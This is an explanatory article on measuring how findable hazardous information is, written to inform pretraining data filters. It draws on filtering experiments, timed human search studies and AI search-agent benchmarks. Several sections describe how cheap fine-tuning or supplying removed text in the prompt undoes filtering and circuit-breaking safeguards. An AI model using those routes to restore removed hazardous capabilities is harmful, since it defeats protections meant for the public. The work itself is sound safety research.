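# Estimating how easily hazardous information can be found, for writing training-data filter criteria

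## Pretraining filters and the meaning of findability

A large language model learns from text. Its developer gathers hundreds of billions of words, most of them from the web, and trains the model to predict each next word from the ones before it. The finished model can then repeat and recombine much of what the text contained, including passages that could help someone cause serious harm. A pretraining data filter is a procedure that removes chosen documents or passages before this training begins. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage. In shorter stages afterwards the developer teaches the model to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests.)

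Developers like filters because refusals are easy to undo. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can train a refusal away in a few hundred steps. Removing hazardous text before training is harder to undo, but much of that text is already public. Deleting a passage that most people could find in ten minutes with a search engine does little to hinder an attacker, and the model may lose some legitimate science. But if almost nobody could find or follow a public passage, a model trained on it might give people something they would not otherwise have had. Whether a filter should exempt public material is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how easily people can find it.

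### How a filter works

A filter starts as a page of written criteria. With mechanical clock repair as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, the criteria might require the developer to remove any text detailed enough for a reader to take a clock movement apart and put it back together, and to keep histories of clockmaking, sale listings and museum guides. People who know the subject, or a language model working from the criteria, then label thousands of example documents "remove" or "keep". The labels settle cases the criteria left open, such as a novel with one very precise chapter about a watchmaker.

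Next the developer needs an automatic test fast enough to run over hundreds of millions of documents. The simplest is a blocklist, which flags any document containing enough of the terms on a list. A classifier is a smaller model that learns from the labelled examples and gives each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which documents are flagged. A low threshold raises recall (the share of target documents that the filter flags) and usually lowers precision (the share of flagged documents that are targets). The developer deletes the flagged documents, adds other text to keep the amount of training the same, and trains the model.

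Filters can hide single tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, instead of deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous information. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

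Classifiers also make large mistakes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that an existing safety classifier had put in its most severe class. Only 2.7 percent belonged there, and 61 percent were benign documents such as safety data sheets, source code and spam. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that bad curation may become apparent only at the end of a long training run. The developer therefore has to settle the criteria early, using evidence that does not come from the finished model.

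### Two filtering experiments

The most detailed public test comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only how the data was filtered. They aimed to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that specialists consider related to biological weapons but harmless enough to test openly. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent.

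A language model extracted technical terms for the blocklist from 15,231 papers on the target subject. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in target papers rather than general biology, which left 6,178 terms. The list flagged any document containing at least two of them. On a labelled test set, it flagged 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were on target. The strong filter deleted every flagged document. The weak filter did the same in the main training stage, but in a short final stage on higher-quality text it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which kept about half of them. Even the most computationally intensive version of the pipeline added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

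The team first had to fix the benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on it. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

| Model | Documents removed, main / final stage | Target questions, multiple choice | Target questions, answers rated singly | Average of four general benchmarks |
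|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% / 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% / 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models score at chance in the second format but well above it in the first, perhaps because test-taking tricks still help on some of those questions. Their general ability hardly changed, although the filter removed about one in twelve documents, most of them probably harmless.

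The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further, on 305 million tokens of papers on the target subject for 10,000 steps. Scores rose, but the filtered models still finished below the unfiltered one. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen subjects, returned to the unfiltered level after a small fraction of that training. The team estimated that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training.

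In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They compared six ways of scoring documents, from matching names on a list to asking a large model whether a text broke a written set of rules. They had no labelled documents, so they made some by having a model answer harmless and hazardous science questions. On this synthetic test, the large model did best, with an F1 score (a joint measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole collection.

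They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with equal numbers of documents. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because it counts only the points above the 25 percent that guessing would score, and filtering removed 2.9 of those 8.7 points. That is a fair way to count, but it also shows that the unfiltered model had little accuracy to lose.

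When Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second check on the small one's decisions, the filter stopped working, and the score on hazardous questions even rose slightly. This two-stage filter had performed best on synthetic documents but performed worst on real ones. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic examples.

In both experiments, the labels record what a document is about. Neither team describes a label for how easily a person could get the same information elsewhere.

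### What happens when someone supplies the missing text

Many language models can now search the web before they answer, and filtering training data doesn't remove anything from the web. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested what a filtered model can do with a removed fact when the prompt supplies it. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers in their collection of target documents. Each question had to have a single answer that experts would know, and had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested every model twice, "closed-book" with the question alone and "open-book" with the abstract included in the prompt.

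The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book questions but almost as well as the unfiltered model on open-book ones. The filter had removed the facts but left the models' ability to use them when the prompt supplied them almost intact. Circuit breaking did better on open-book questions, and models with both protections failed to answer even with the abstract in the prompt. But no combination of defences held when the attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

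EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work, likens the open-book condition to "RAG with perfect retrieval". In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents fetched for it. The experiment did not test search, because the model always received the right abstract, with no irrelevant or contradictory text. The team had also chosen questions that the abstract made trivial. For a filtered model with a search tool, the chance of a right answer is roughly the chance that the search finds the right passage, multiplied by the chance that the model answers correctly once it has the passage. The experiment fixed the first probability at 1 and measured the second under favorable conditions.

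The filter's value depends on the first number, how often a search finds the passage. Suppose a filtered model answers correctly 90 percent of the time when it has the passage. If searches find the passage 95 percent of the time, the model succeeds in about 86 percent of attempts, and the filter has achieved little. If they find it only 5 percent of the time, the model succeeds in about 5 percent of attempts, ignoring lucky guesses, and the filter has done most of what its developer hoped.

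O'Brien and colleagues add in a footnote that if a search tool can fetch the information, the model probably offers little uplift (how much better people perform with an AI model than comparable people do without it), because people could use the same tool themselves. This is right for a fact that anyone can recognise and understand, but less convincing for a dense technical paper, which a person may find and still need the model to explain.

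*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences now available, on the ground that nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. Fine-tuning can still teach the model that capability, however, sometimes with little money or data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) restored the filtered ability of their largest protein-sequence model for about 80 dollars of computing time. They also estimated that one of the fine-tuning runs on the 6.9-billion-parameter models cost about 50 dollars, though those runs had not closed the whole gap. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess games but withheld the training signal for replies to check.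 Once the signal returned, the most advanced model needed less than 1 percent of the data that a fresh model needs, or 3 to 7.5 percent counting a warm-up phase. This share fell as the models improved.

In all of these experiments, the attacker starts with the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their price is for an attacker who already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the real obstacle, since WMDP and its collections of papers cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. A filter's durability therefore also depends on how easily someone can gather the text it removed.

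### Four meanings of "public"

People call information public in at least four senses. The earlier clock example can illustrate them if we ask what size of mainspring fits a particular mantel clock that went out of production decades ago.

The answer is published if someone has put it where others may lawfully see it. For example, the maker may have printed it on a service sheet, one copy of which is in a local museum. The answer is indexed if a search system holds a record that a query could match. If the museum posts a scan of the sheet under the title "Workshop papers, box 14" without converting the image to text, the sheet is online, but a search for the clock's name will not match it. The answer is findable if a real person looking for the answer, rather than for the sheet, would reach it in reasonable time. An indexed sheet may fail this test if it ranks below four hundred sale listings.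 The answer is usable if that person can act on what the sheet contains. This sheet gives the spring as a gauge number in a system that the trade has abandoned, so a reader who finds it still cannot buy the spring without the conversion table.

The four usually come in that order, but not always. If a retired repairer posts the measurement in millimetres on a forum, the answer is easy to find and use, even though the maker's sheet never left the museum. It is therefore safer to ask how easily a piece of information can be found than how easily a document can. A filter deletes documents, but the answer a person is looking for may be in fifty of them, or spread in pieces over several with no single document containing it all.

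### Findability as a probability

Findability puts a number on the matter:

F(item; searcher, time budget, tools, date)

F is the probability that a specified searcher, with stated tools and time, at a stated date, obtains a correct and usable answer. This covers both reaching the page and being able to use it. An F of 0.6 means that about sixty of a hundred people who fit the description would succeed. Each person's own chance may differ from 60 percent, since thirty of them might fail every time because they can't read German.

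The item is a question together with a rule for marking the answers. A subject such as "mantel clock repair" has no findability, but "the mainspring width for this model, to within half a millimetre" does. Relaxing the tolerance changes it. Some items are bundles, sets of separate pieces of information that are useful only when all are found and combined. If a repair needs five facts, each with a findability of 0.8, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the others, then F for the bundle is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If one handbook contains all five, F may be close to 0.8.

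An estimate of findability assumes a searcher with particular skills, languages, subscriptions and subject knowledge. A clockmaker searching for a clock part, for example, already knows what it is called, and that alone may halve the search. An estimate made with graduate students as searchers applies to graduate students, and a developer worried about other people has to justify extending it to them.

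The time budget is the longest time a searcher gets before the search counts as unsuccessful. With everything else fixed, F never falls as the budget grows, so a single value doesn't show how F changes with time. Two items may both have an F of 0.3 after half an hour, but one may reach 0.9 by evening while the other stays at 0.3 because the sheet is still in its box.

The searcher's tools include search engines, library access, translation software and now AI systems. Of the inputs to the estimate, the tools need the most care to specify. If the searcher may ask a chatbot that was trained on the service sheet, the estimate will include help that the filter is meant to remove. Banning all AI systems keeps that help out, but the estimate then describes a way of searching that fewer and fewer people use.

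The date matters because F can rise or fall even if nobody has learned anything new about clocks. This can happen when a forum closes, a museum runs text recognition over its scans, or a search engine changes its ranking. A developer also fixes the training data at one date, while people may use the model for years afterwards.

### Counterfactual availability

Findability describes a search without the model's help, but a developer deciding whether to filter an item needs to compare two probabilities. T is the probability that a person succeeds with a model trained on the item, and U is the probability that the same kind of person succeeds with an otherwise identical model that was not trained on it. In both cases the person can still use every other route, including search engines, libraries, colleagues and other developers' models. Counterfactual availability is the extent to which a person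 could get the same help if the model had not been trained on the item. It is high when U is nearly as large as T, and the difference T − U is how much training on the item adds to the probability of success.

The figures below are invented.

| Clock-repair item | T, model trained on it | U, model not trained on it | T − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainspring size, common clock | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 points |
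| Mainspring size, rare clock | 0.60 | 0.10 | 50 points |
| Fitting the spring by hand | 0.12 | 0.10 | 2 points |

People do very well on the common clock with the trained model and almost as well without the training, so a filter would lower their success rate by only five points. They succeed less often on the rare clock even with the trained model, but nearly all of that success comes from the training, so a filter would lower the rate by fifty points. A developer who looked only at how well people do with the trained model would filter information about the common clock, where a filter makes less difference.

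The last row shows that findability alone does not determine a filter's value either. Fitting a spring is a manual skill, and a written account of it helps little. The rare clock and the spring-fitting both have a findability of 0.10, but if U equals F, a filter is worth twenty-five times as much for the clock. High findability does limit how much training on the item can add. A person with a filtered model can always ignore it and search alone, so U should be at least F, and training can add at most 1 − F. That is ten percentage points when F is 0.90 and ninety when F is 0.10, though the actual gain could be anywhere below that.

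The ceiling assumes that a filtered model does not hinder the search, but a filtered model could mislead the user. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models medical questions, some of the answers were mostly coherent but entirely false. A user who trusted those answers would have done better with a search engine.

U may more often be higher than F, because a filtered model can still search and read. Suppose that 10% of people find the rare clock's spring unaided, but 45% find it with a filtered model that has web access, because the model tries the German trade name and converts the gauge number. Training on the service sheet then adds 15 percentage points instead of 50. The open-book result suggests that this could happen in practice. Human uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others without, come closest to measuring such differences directly,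 though few developers would train a second large model just to measure U.

### The four steps of a search

A search can fail at any of four steps, and two items with the same F may fail at different ones. The searcher first has to locate a page that contains the answer, which takes the right search terms and a search system that responds to them. They then have to recognise the right page among thirty open tabs. A novice may scroll past the service sheet because it uses the factory's internal number for the clock. Next, they have to understand the page, including the gauge number, the abbreviations and the German. Finally, they have to check the answer. One forum post gives 19 millimetres and another gives 21, so the searcher has to decide which to trust or find a third source that settles it.

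Each step depends on the ones before it, so F is the product of four probabilities, each measured among the searchers who reached that step. With invented values of 0.9 for locating, 0.8 for recognising, 0.7 for understanding and 0.9 for checking, F is about 0.45, so more than half of the searchers fail even though most succeed at each step they reach.

The division also shows where an AI model makes a difference. In the open-book test, the model did not have to locate, recognise or check anything. It only had to understand the material, and the questions were chosen to be easy at that step. If people fail to locate an item, a model trained on it may add a great deal. If they locate it at once but cannot understand it, a filtered model may be able to explain the page to them, in which case deleting the page from the training data protects little.

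Methods of estimating findability cover different steps. Counts of citations, copies and index entries help estimate almost only how easily a page can be located. An AI search agent, a system that issues queries, opens pages and composes an answer on its own, goes through all four steps, but it may read German easily and trust a bad forum post that a clockmaker would reject. Experts can judge whether a page is hard to understand, but they have trouble imagining how someone could fail to recognise it. A timed search by people covers all four steps, but if only the final answer is marked, a searcher who guessed between 19 and 21 and chose 19 counts as a success. Participants in the internet-only control arm of an uplift study, who may use the web but not the AI model under test, usually have to carry out a task using what they find, so their results combine all four steps with skill at the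 task.

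## Timed search tasks with human searchers

The most direct way to estimate findability is to give people a question, a web browser and a time limit, and count how many find the right answer. Search engine researchers have long run such experiments. *Unexplored Frontiers* (2023), a review of web search studies, covers 124 experiments with simulated tasks, 36 of which recorded how long each task took. The idea of using failed searches as evidence that a question is hard to look up goes back largely to GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a test for AI models.

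### "Google-proof" questions

David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA at the end of 2023. Experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer with a search engine. To check this, the team had people try questions inside and outside their own fields. According to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, the experts tested one another's questions, so physicists, for example, attempted the chemistry questions.

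*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people from outside a question's field got 34 percent right, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent excluding questions they later judged to be flawed.

The outsiders' score of 34 percent overstates how often they found the answer, because guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. If everyone who failed to find an answer guessed at random, only about 12 percent of the searches succeeded (12 percent, plus a quarter of the remaining 88, makes 34). The same calculation for the experts gives 53 percent. The experts also missed about a third of the questions, so searching was not the only difficulty. A physicist may have had the right chemistry page open and not understood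 it, and the accuracy figures don't separate that failure from never reaching the page.

AI models have since come close to a perfect score on GPQA Diamond, the subset of GPQA that developers mostly report. It contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39 percent on it when GPQA came out. GPT-6 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' public ranking, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, with 96.3 percent. The top score on Vals AI's ranking, *GPQA Diamond*, was 95.45 percent on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Artificial Analysis lists human scores of 65 percent for experts and 34 percent for outsiders beside the Diamond scores,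 but these appear to be for the full set. Because of how the Diamond questions were selected, experts should score higher on them and outsiders lower.

So "Google-proof" was true of skilled outsiders using the web of 2023. Someone who pastes the same question into a current model will usually get the right answer. The questions are unchanged, but their findability has risen steeply for anyone whose tools include such a model. (BrowseComp, a later benchmark, applies the idea of hard-to-find questions to AI search agents.)

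### Running a timed search

A developer using this method for a filter starts with the written criteria. Searchers cannot look up a criterion such as "text detailed enough to take a clock movement apart and put it back together", so specialists list the pieces of information that such a text would contain. They then write a question for each piece, with a marking key that sets how exact the answer must be.

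The wording of a question can give searchers terms they would otherwise have to find. For example, asking someone to find "the mainspring width of this movement" for a clock gives them the word *mainspring*. Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015), in *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, dealt with this by turning each question into a "backstory", a short everyday situation that explains what the person needs to know. Where they could, they used pronouns in the final question so that people wouldn't copy it into the search box. A backstory for the clock question might be that your grandmother's mantel clock stops after a day, a repairer blames the part that drives it, and you want to order the right replacement. The searcher then has to find out what the part is called.

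The developer can't give volunteers questions about hazardous information, because they would learn the answers and leave a trail of queries. Volunteers instead receive proxy items, which are harmless questions whose answers should be equally hard to find. A specialist who is cleared to see the hazardous item fills in a form about where its answer is, without writing down the answer. The form records, for example, how many pages contain the answer, their language, whether they are behind a paywall, whether they use everyday words or trade names, and how many facts the searcher must combine. A colleague then looks for a harmless question with the same entries. If the mantel clock stands in for the hazardous subject, a proxy might ask about a part for a discontinued sewing machine, described only in one scanned German leaflet that uses an abandoned system of sizes. A proxy item is matched on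 search difficulty and can come from any subject, whereas the "proxy" knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment was harmless biology close to the hazardous kind.

The form also needs an entry for the kind of thinking the question demands. In *Understanding user search processes across varying cognitive levels* (2019), the time people spent actively searching per question differed strongly between levels of cognitive complexity. Bailey and colleagues used three levels: remembering a fact, understanding something, and analysing it. When four people sorted 180 search topics into these levels, they agreed almost perfectly on the fact questions (0.91, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on the analytical ones (0.46). A developer can therefore match simple fact questions on this feature with some confidence, but matching a question that requires weighing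 several sources is closer to guesswork.

Searchers must fit the searcher profile, the set of skills and knowledge that the estimate assumes. Testing their skills and knowledge is better than asking about them. *Searchers Seeking* (2014) describes an experiment in which 48 people looked for news items without using the most obvious search terms. The most common self-rating for thinking of synonyms was 7 out of 10 before the experiment, and the average was 4 afterwards. A short quiz before the search is also useful for identifying people who already know the answer. In *Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* (2018), crowd workers answered questions on their topic without the web before they began searching.

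The developer then fixes the tools and the time budget. Everyone gets the same list of permitted search engines, databases and translation software, and a clear rule about AI systems. A long budget is more informative than a short one, because a four-hour test also shows how many people had succeeded after thirty minutes, although people who know they have four hours may start more slowly. People also improve with practice and then tire, so the order of the questions should vary between participants. *Impact of Response Latency on User Behaviour in Mobile Web Search* (2021) describes a study that varied the order with a Latin square, which puts each task in each position equally often. Its participants had five minutes per question and knew in advance that they might not find a satisfying answer. That warning is worth giving, because people who assume that every question has an answer may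 search for longer than they would at home.

During the search, software logs every query and every page opened. The 2018 study of crowd workers also recorded mouse movements, clicks and key presses. Researchers can use such a log to see which of the four steps went wrong. A searcher who never opened the leaflet failed to locate it, and one who left it after eight seconds probably failed to recognise it. The internet-only control arms of uplift studies can provide similar logs.

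Finally, two people mark each answer against the key without knowing who gave it, how long it took or which group the searcher belonged to. For each searcher, the researchers record the time to a correct answer, or that they found none within the time limit. A wrong answer counts as a failure but should be recorded separately from giving up, because a searcher who trusts a wrong answer may go on to order the wrong part.

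*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should report when it compares an AI model with people on a chemical or biological test. The list, which also suits timed searches, includes the number of participants and their qualifications, how the developer recruited and motivated them, what resources and how much time they had, how much of that time they used, and the uncertainty in the result.

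### What an unfinished search means

Suppose that twelve people search for the sewing-machine part, with a limit of 60 minutes. Seven succeed, after 9, 14, 22, 27, 35, 41 and 56 minutes, and five are still searching at the end. The seven who succeeded took 29 minutes on average, but reporting that as the average for the whole group would understate the search time, because the other five would have needed more than 60 minutes. How much more is unknown, and statisticians call such observations right-censored. Failing to find the answer within the limit doesn't mean that it cannot be found.

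A cumulative success curve uses all twelve people. It plots, for each moment, the share who have succeeded so far.

| Minutes | Successes so far | Estimated findability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 of 12 | 17% | 5% to 45% |
| 30 | 4 of 12 | 33% | 14% to 61% |
| 45 | 6 of 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 60 | 7 of 12 | 58% | 32% to 81% |

The curve estimates F for every time budget up to an hour. It is still rising at one hour, so more searchers would probably have succeeded in a longer test. If it had been flat since the twentieth minute, that would suggest that the remaining searchers were stuck.

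The calculation needs one more step if somebody leaves early. Suppose that one of the five unsuccessful searchers lost their internet connection after 30 minutes. Counting that person as a failure gives 7 of 12, or 58 percent, and leaving them out gives 7 of 11, or 64 percent. The first figure ignores that they might have succeeded later, and the second throws away half an hour of unsuccessful searching. The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids both errors. *Too much information* (2022) uses it for computer programs that solve logic problems, some of which the researchers stopped before they had finished. At each time when someone succeeds, let n be the number of people still searching just before and d the number who succeed. The estimated probability of still having no answer at time t is

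S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all success times up to t

and the estimated findability is 1 − S(t). After 27 minutes, four of the twelve have succeeded and S is 8/12. The broken connection leaves seven people searching, so the last three successes multiply S by 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5. The result is 0.38, which puts findability at 62 percent.

This works only if the reason for leaving is unrelated to the search. If that person gave up because they were making no progress, the estimator would wrongly assign them the same chance of later success as those who carried on. Someone who gives up should stay in the count as unsuccessful until the time limit, which brings the estimate back to 58 percent.

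The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. With p for the observed share, n for the number of searchers and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If 7 of 12 searchers find the information, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all such searchers who would find it runs from about 32 to 81 percent. This result shows little more than that the information is neither trivial nor almost impossible to find. If the true share were 58 percent and two teams each ran the test with twelve new searchers, their results would differ by 25 points or more about three times in ten. About 90 searchers are needed to narrow the interval to ten points either side. Twelve people answering eight questions each would not give the same precision, because a person who is bad at one search is likely to be bad at the others.

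If none of ten searchers finds the information, the true findability, F, could still be as high as about 26 percent (the one-sided 95 percent bound). The chance that all ten fail is (1 − F)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when F is about 0.26. To bring the bound below 5 percent, the developer needs 59 searchers, all of whom fail.

### A search that lasted three years

An hour is a short time for a determined searcher. The best-known longer test is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran from 1964 to 1967. The laboratory asked a few young physicists to produce a credible weapon design using only public information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records, from which government reviewers removed nearly all the technical content.

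The design resembled a modern timed search. The laboratory chose two physicists with recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could read any unclassified publication and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified material. The supervising committee dealt with them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. The physicists also recorded what they had known at the start and where they suspected secrets had leaked to them.

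The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work was unfinished when the year ended, so it extended the appointments. The team completed its final draft report in December 1966. The physicists did not learn that their design would have worked until after the final briefing at Livermore. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon without secret information. If it had kept to the one-year limit, it would have recorded an unfinished search, and readers might have taken that as evidence that the information could not be found.

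The experiment tested much more than searching, because the physicists had to understand what they found, combine it and do original calculations. It also involved only one team, and by the arithmetic above, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. The team was far from typical. Its members were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested when asked that not just any three physicists could have done it. The result shows that a very able team with years to work on it could do the task, but not how often other teams would succeed.

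Three years may be an overestimate. Two reviewers at the time pointed out that the team had chosen a slower route because it was the more interesting problem, whereas a government might have wanted quick results.

The Department of Energy still withholds the list of publications that the team consulted, although all of them were unclassified. The list would spare the next searcher most of the work of finding and recognising the right pages. Records from timed searches pose the same problem, so the forms that describe where hazardous answers can be found need more protection than the volunteers' answers about sewing machines.

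### How far the results can be trusted

What searchers find depends a lot on the words they type. Bailey and colleagues showed their backstories to crowd workers and asked for the first query each would enter. After cleaning, they had 7,969 queries on 180 topics, of which 5,046 were distinct. For a topic about successful recycling projects, nearly half of the 44 queries occurred only once. The team then ran the queries through a search program and scored the results by how many relevant documents came near the top.

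To compare the sources of variation, they used partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that one factor explains once the others are accounted for. Depending on how they scored the results, it was 0.53 to 0.59 for the wording of the query, 0.19 to 0.28 for the search system and 0.11 to 0.18 for the topic. Some of the lead for wording is an artefact, because the analysis had about 5,000 wordings and only about 150 systems. Going by the published statistics, a factor with about 5,000 values would reach roughly 0.2 even if wording made no difference, but the effect is still large. Wording also varies widely in other data. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) uses a collection in which 263 workers, who had seen only the backstories, wrote 5,744 different queries for 100 topics.

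One person's failure is weak evidence that an item is hard to find, because someone else might have thought of a better search term. Whole searches should vary less between people than first queries do, because people try again. Participants in *Searchers Seeking* entered seven or eight queries per task.

Personalised results add to the variation. A search engine may rank pages by location, language and earlier searches, so two people who enter the same query can see different pages. Researchers can make the test easier to repeat by giving everyone a fresh browser profile set to the same location. But a clockmaker who often searches for clocks may then get worse results in the test than at home.

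The choice of participants can bias the estimate, and adding more participants won't correct the bias. Of the studies that *Unexplored Frontiers* reviewed, 75 percent used only students and academics.

Volunteers also have less reason to persist than someone who wants the information. In *Search Timelines* (2025), which tested a tool for keeping track of one's searches, participants had up to 15 minutes for a first session. All of them stopped early, and those with the ordinary interface had more than half of their time left. They may have been saving effort for the next session, but reporting only the 15-minute limit would overstate how long they searched. Paying for correct answers helps a little. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies, mostly of mathematics questions rather than web searches, and average accuracy was higher with a reward in 19 of 27 comparisons.

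Weak motivation and short time limits make an item look harder to find than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated human group can make an AI model seem more dangerous than it is, because the model is compared with people who could have done better. Similarly, underestimating how easily an item can be found makes a pretraining filter look more useful than it will be.

These problems affect harmless and hazardous questions alike. Using proxy items adds another, because nobody can tell from the volunteers' results whether a proxy was as hard to find as the item it replaced. Staying close to the hazardous subject doesn't guarantee a match. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes two tests of laboratory methods and troubleshooting in neighbouring fields, one of which excludes explicitly hazardous material. Human experts scored 21.1 percent on the test with the exclusion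 and 31 percent on the other, although different experts may account for some of the gap.

A developer can test the matching procedure on harmless material by filling in the form for thirty clock questions, matching each with a sewing-machine question, and having people search for the answers to both. If clock questions with a findability of 0.3 are often matched with sewing-machine questions at 0.8, the form is missing something important. Even a procedure that passes this test could fail on hazardous items, because authors may deliberately leave out details and websites may take pages down, both of which are rare for sewing-machine leaflets. Proxies would then make the hazardous information look easier to find than it is. Checking for this would require a small group of vetted specialists to search for some of the real items under secure conditions, and specialists are seldom the searchers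 the profile describes.

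## AI search agents as a repeatable search test

Measuring one item's findability to within ten percentage points takes about 90 people, and anyone who tries the same item twice will remember the first attempt. An AI search agent can repeat the search with no memory of earlier runs. The developer gives it the question that a volunteer would get, caps the number of searches or tokens it may use, and runs it many times. The agent's success rate is the share of runs that end in a correct answer, and the cost per success is the average cost of a run divided by that rate. If an agent finds the mantel clock's mainspring width in 12 of 40 runs, at 50 cents a run, its success rate is 30 percent and each success costs about $1.67.

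Benchmarks often report the share of questions that an agent gets right at least once in four runs, which is much higher than its average over single runs. An agent with a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each run has a 76 percent chance of getting it right at least once in four independent runs. The single-run average is a better estimate of success for a person who asks once and believes the answer, while the four-run figure suits someone who keeps trying and can recognise the right answer on sight.

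### BrowseComp

The best-known test of this kind is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are short, hard to find and easy to check. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers worked backwards, starting from a known fact and adding conditions until nothing else fitted. One published example, reprinted on OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* page, asks for a humorous character who sometimes addresses the audience, once received help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. (It is Plastic Man.)

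The writers checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer. They made the question harder if another person could find the answer within ten minutes. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) notes that they also confirmed that existing models failed, including an early version of OpenAI's own research agent, Deep Research.

In a test for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), people who had to search for at least two hours before giving up solved only 30 percent of these questions. Deep Research, an early agent, scored 51.5 percent, according to Wizwand's leaderboard, *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5 percent for that model, 90.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, each at its best setting. Another leaderboard, Steel.dev, lists 92.2 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol.

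These scores mostly reflect how well an agent finds pages. Understanding the page about Plastic Man takes no expertise. The questions also supply many more clues than the owner of a broken clock would have from the clock alone.

### People and agents on the same questions

Some teams have given people and agents questions from the same set. The ranges below run from the weakest agent tested to the strongest.

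| Questions | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, as tested for *LiveBrowseComp* | 30% | 51–77% |
| LiveBrowseComp, built on facts under 90 days old | 31% | 28–43% |
| EvoBrowseComp, English | 24% | 17–46% |
| EvoBrowseComp, Chinese | 20% | 11–38% |
| WebPuzzle, 25 questions | 44% | 40% (one agent) |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the human figures in *EvoBrowseComp*. They gave six people two hours per question and a browser but no AI assistant. The WebPuzzle figures come from *DeepDiver* (2025), in which five people attempted five questions each, using about six queries and nine pages per question. With 25 questions in total, the gap between 44 and 40 percent on WebPuzzle is a single question.

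The first two rows show that people found old and new facts equally hard, but every agent did 14 to 36 points worse on the new ones. The agents had an advantage on BrowseComp that people did not share, and it had little to do with searching.

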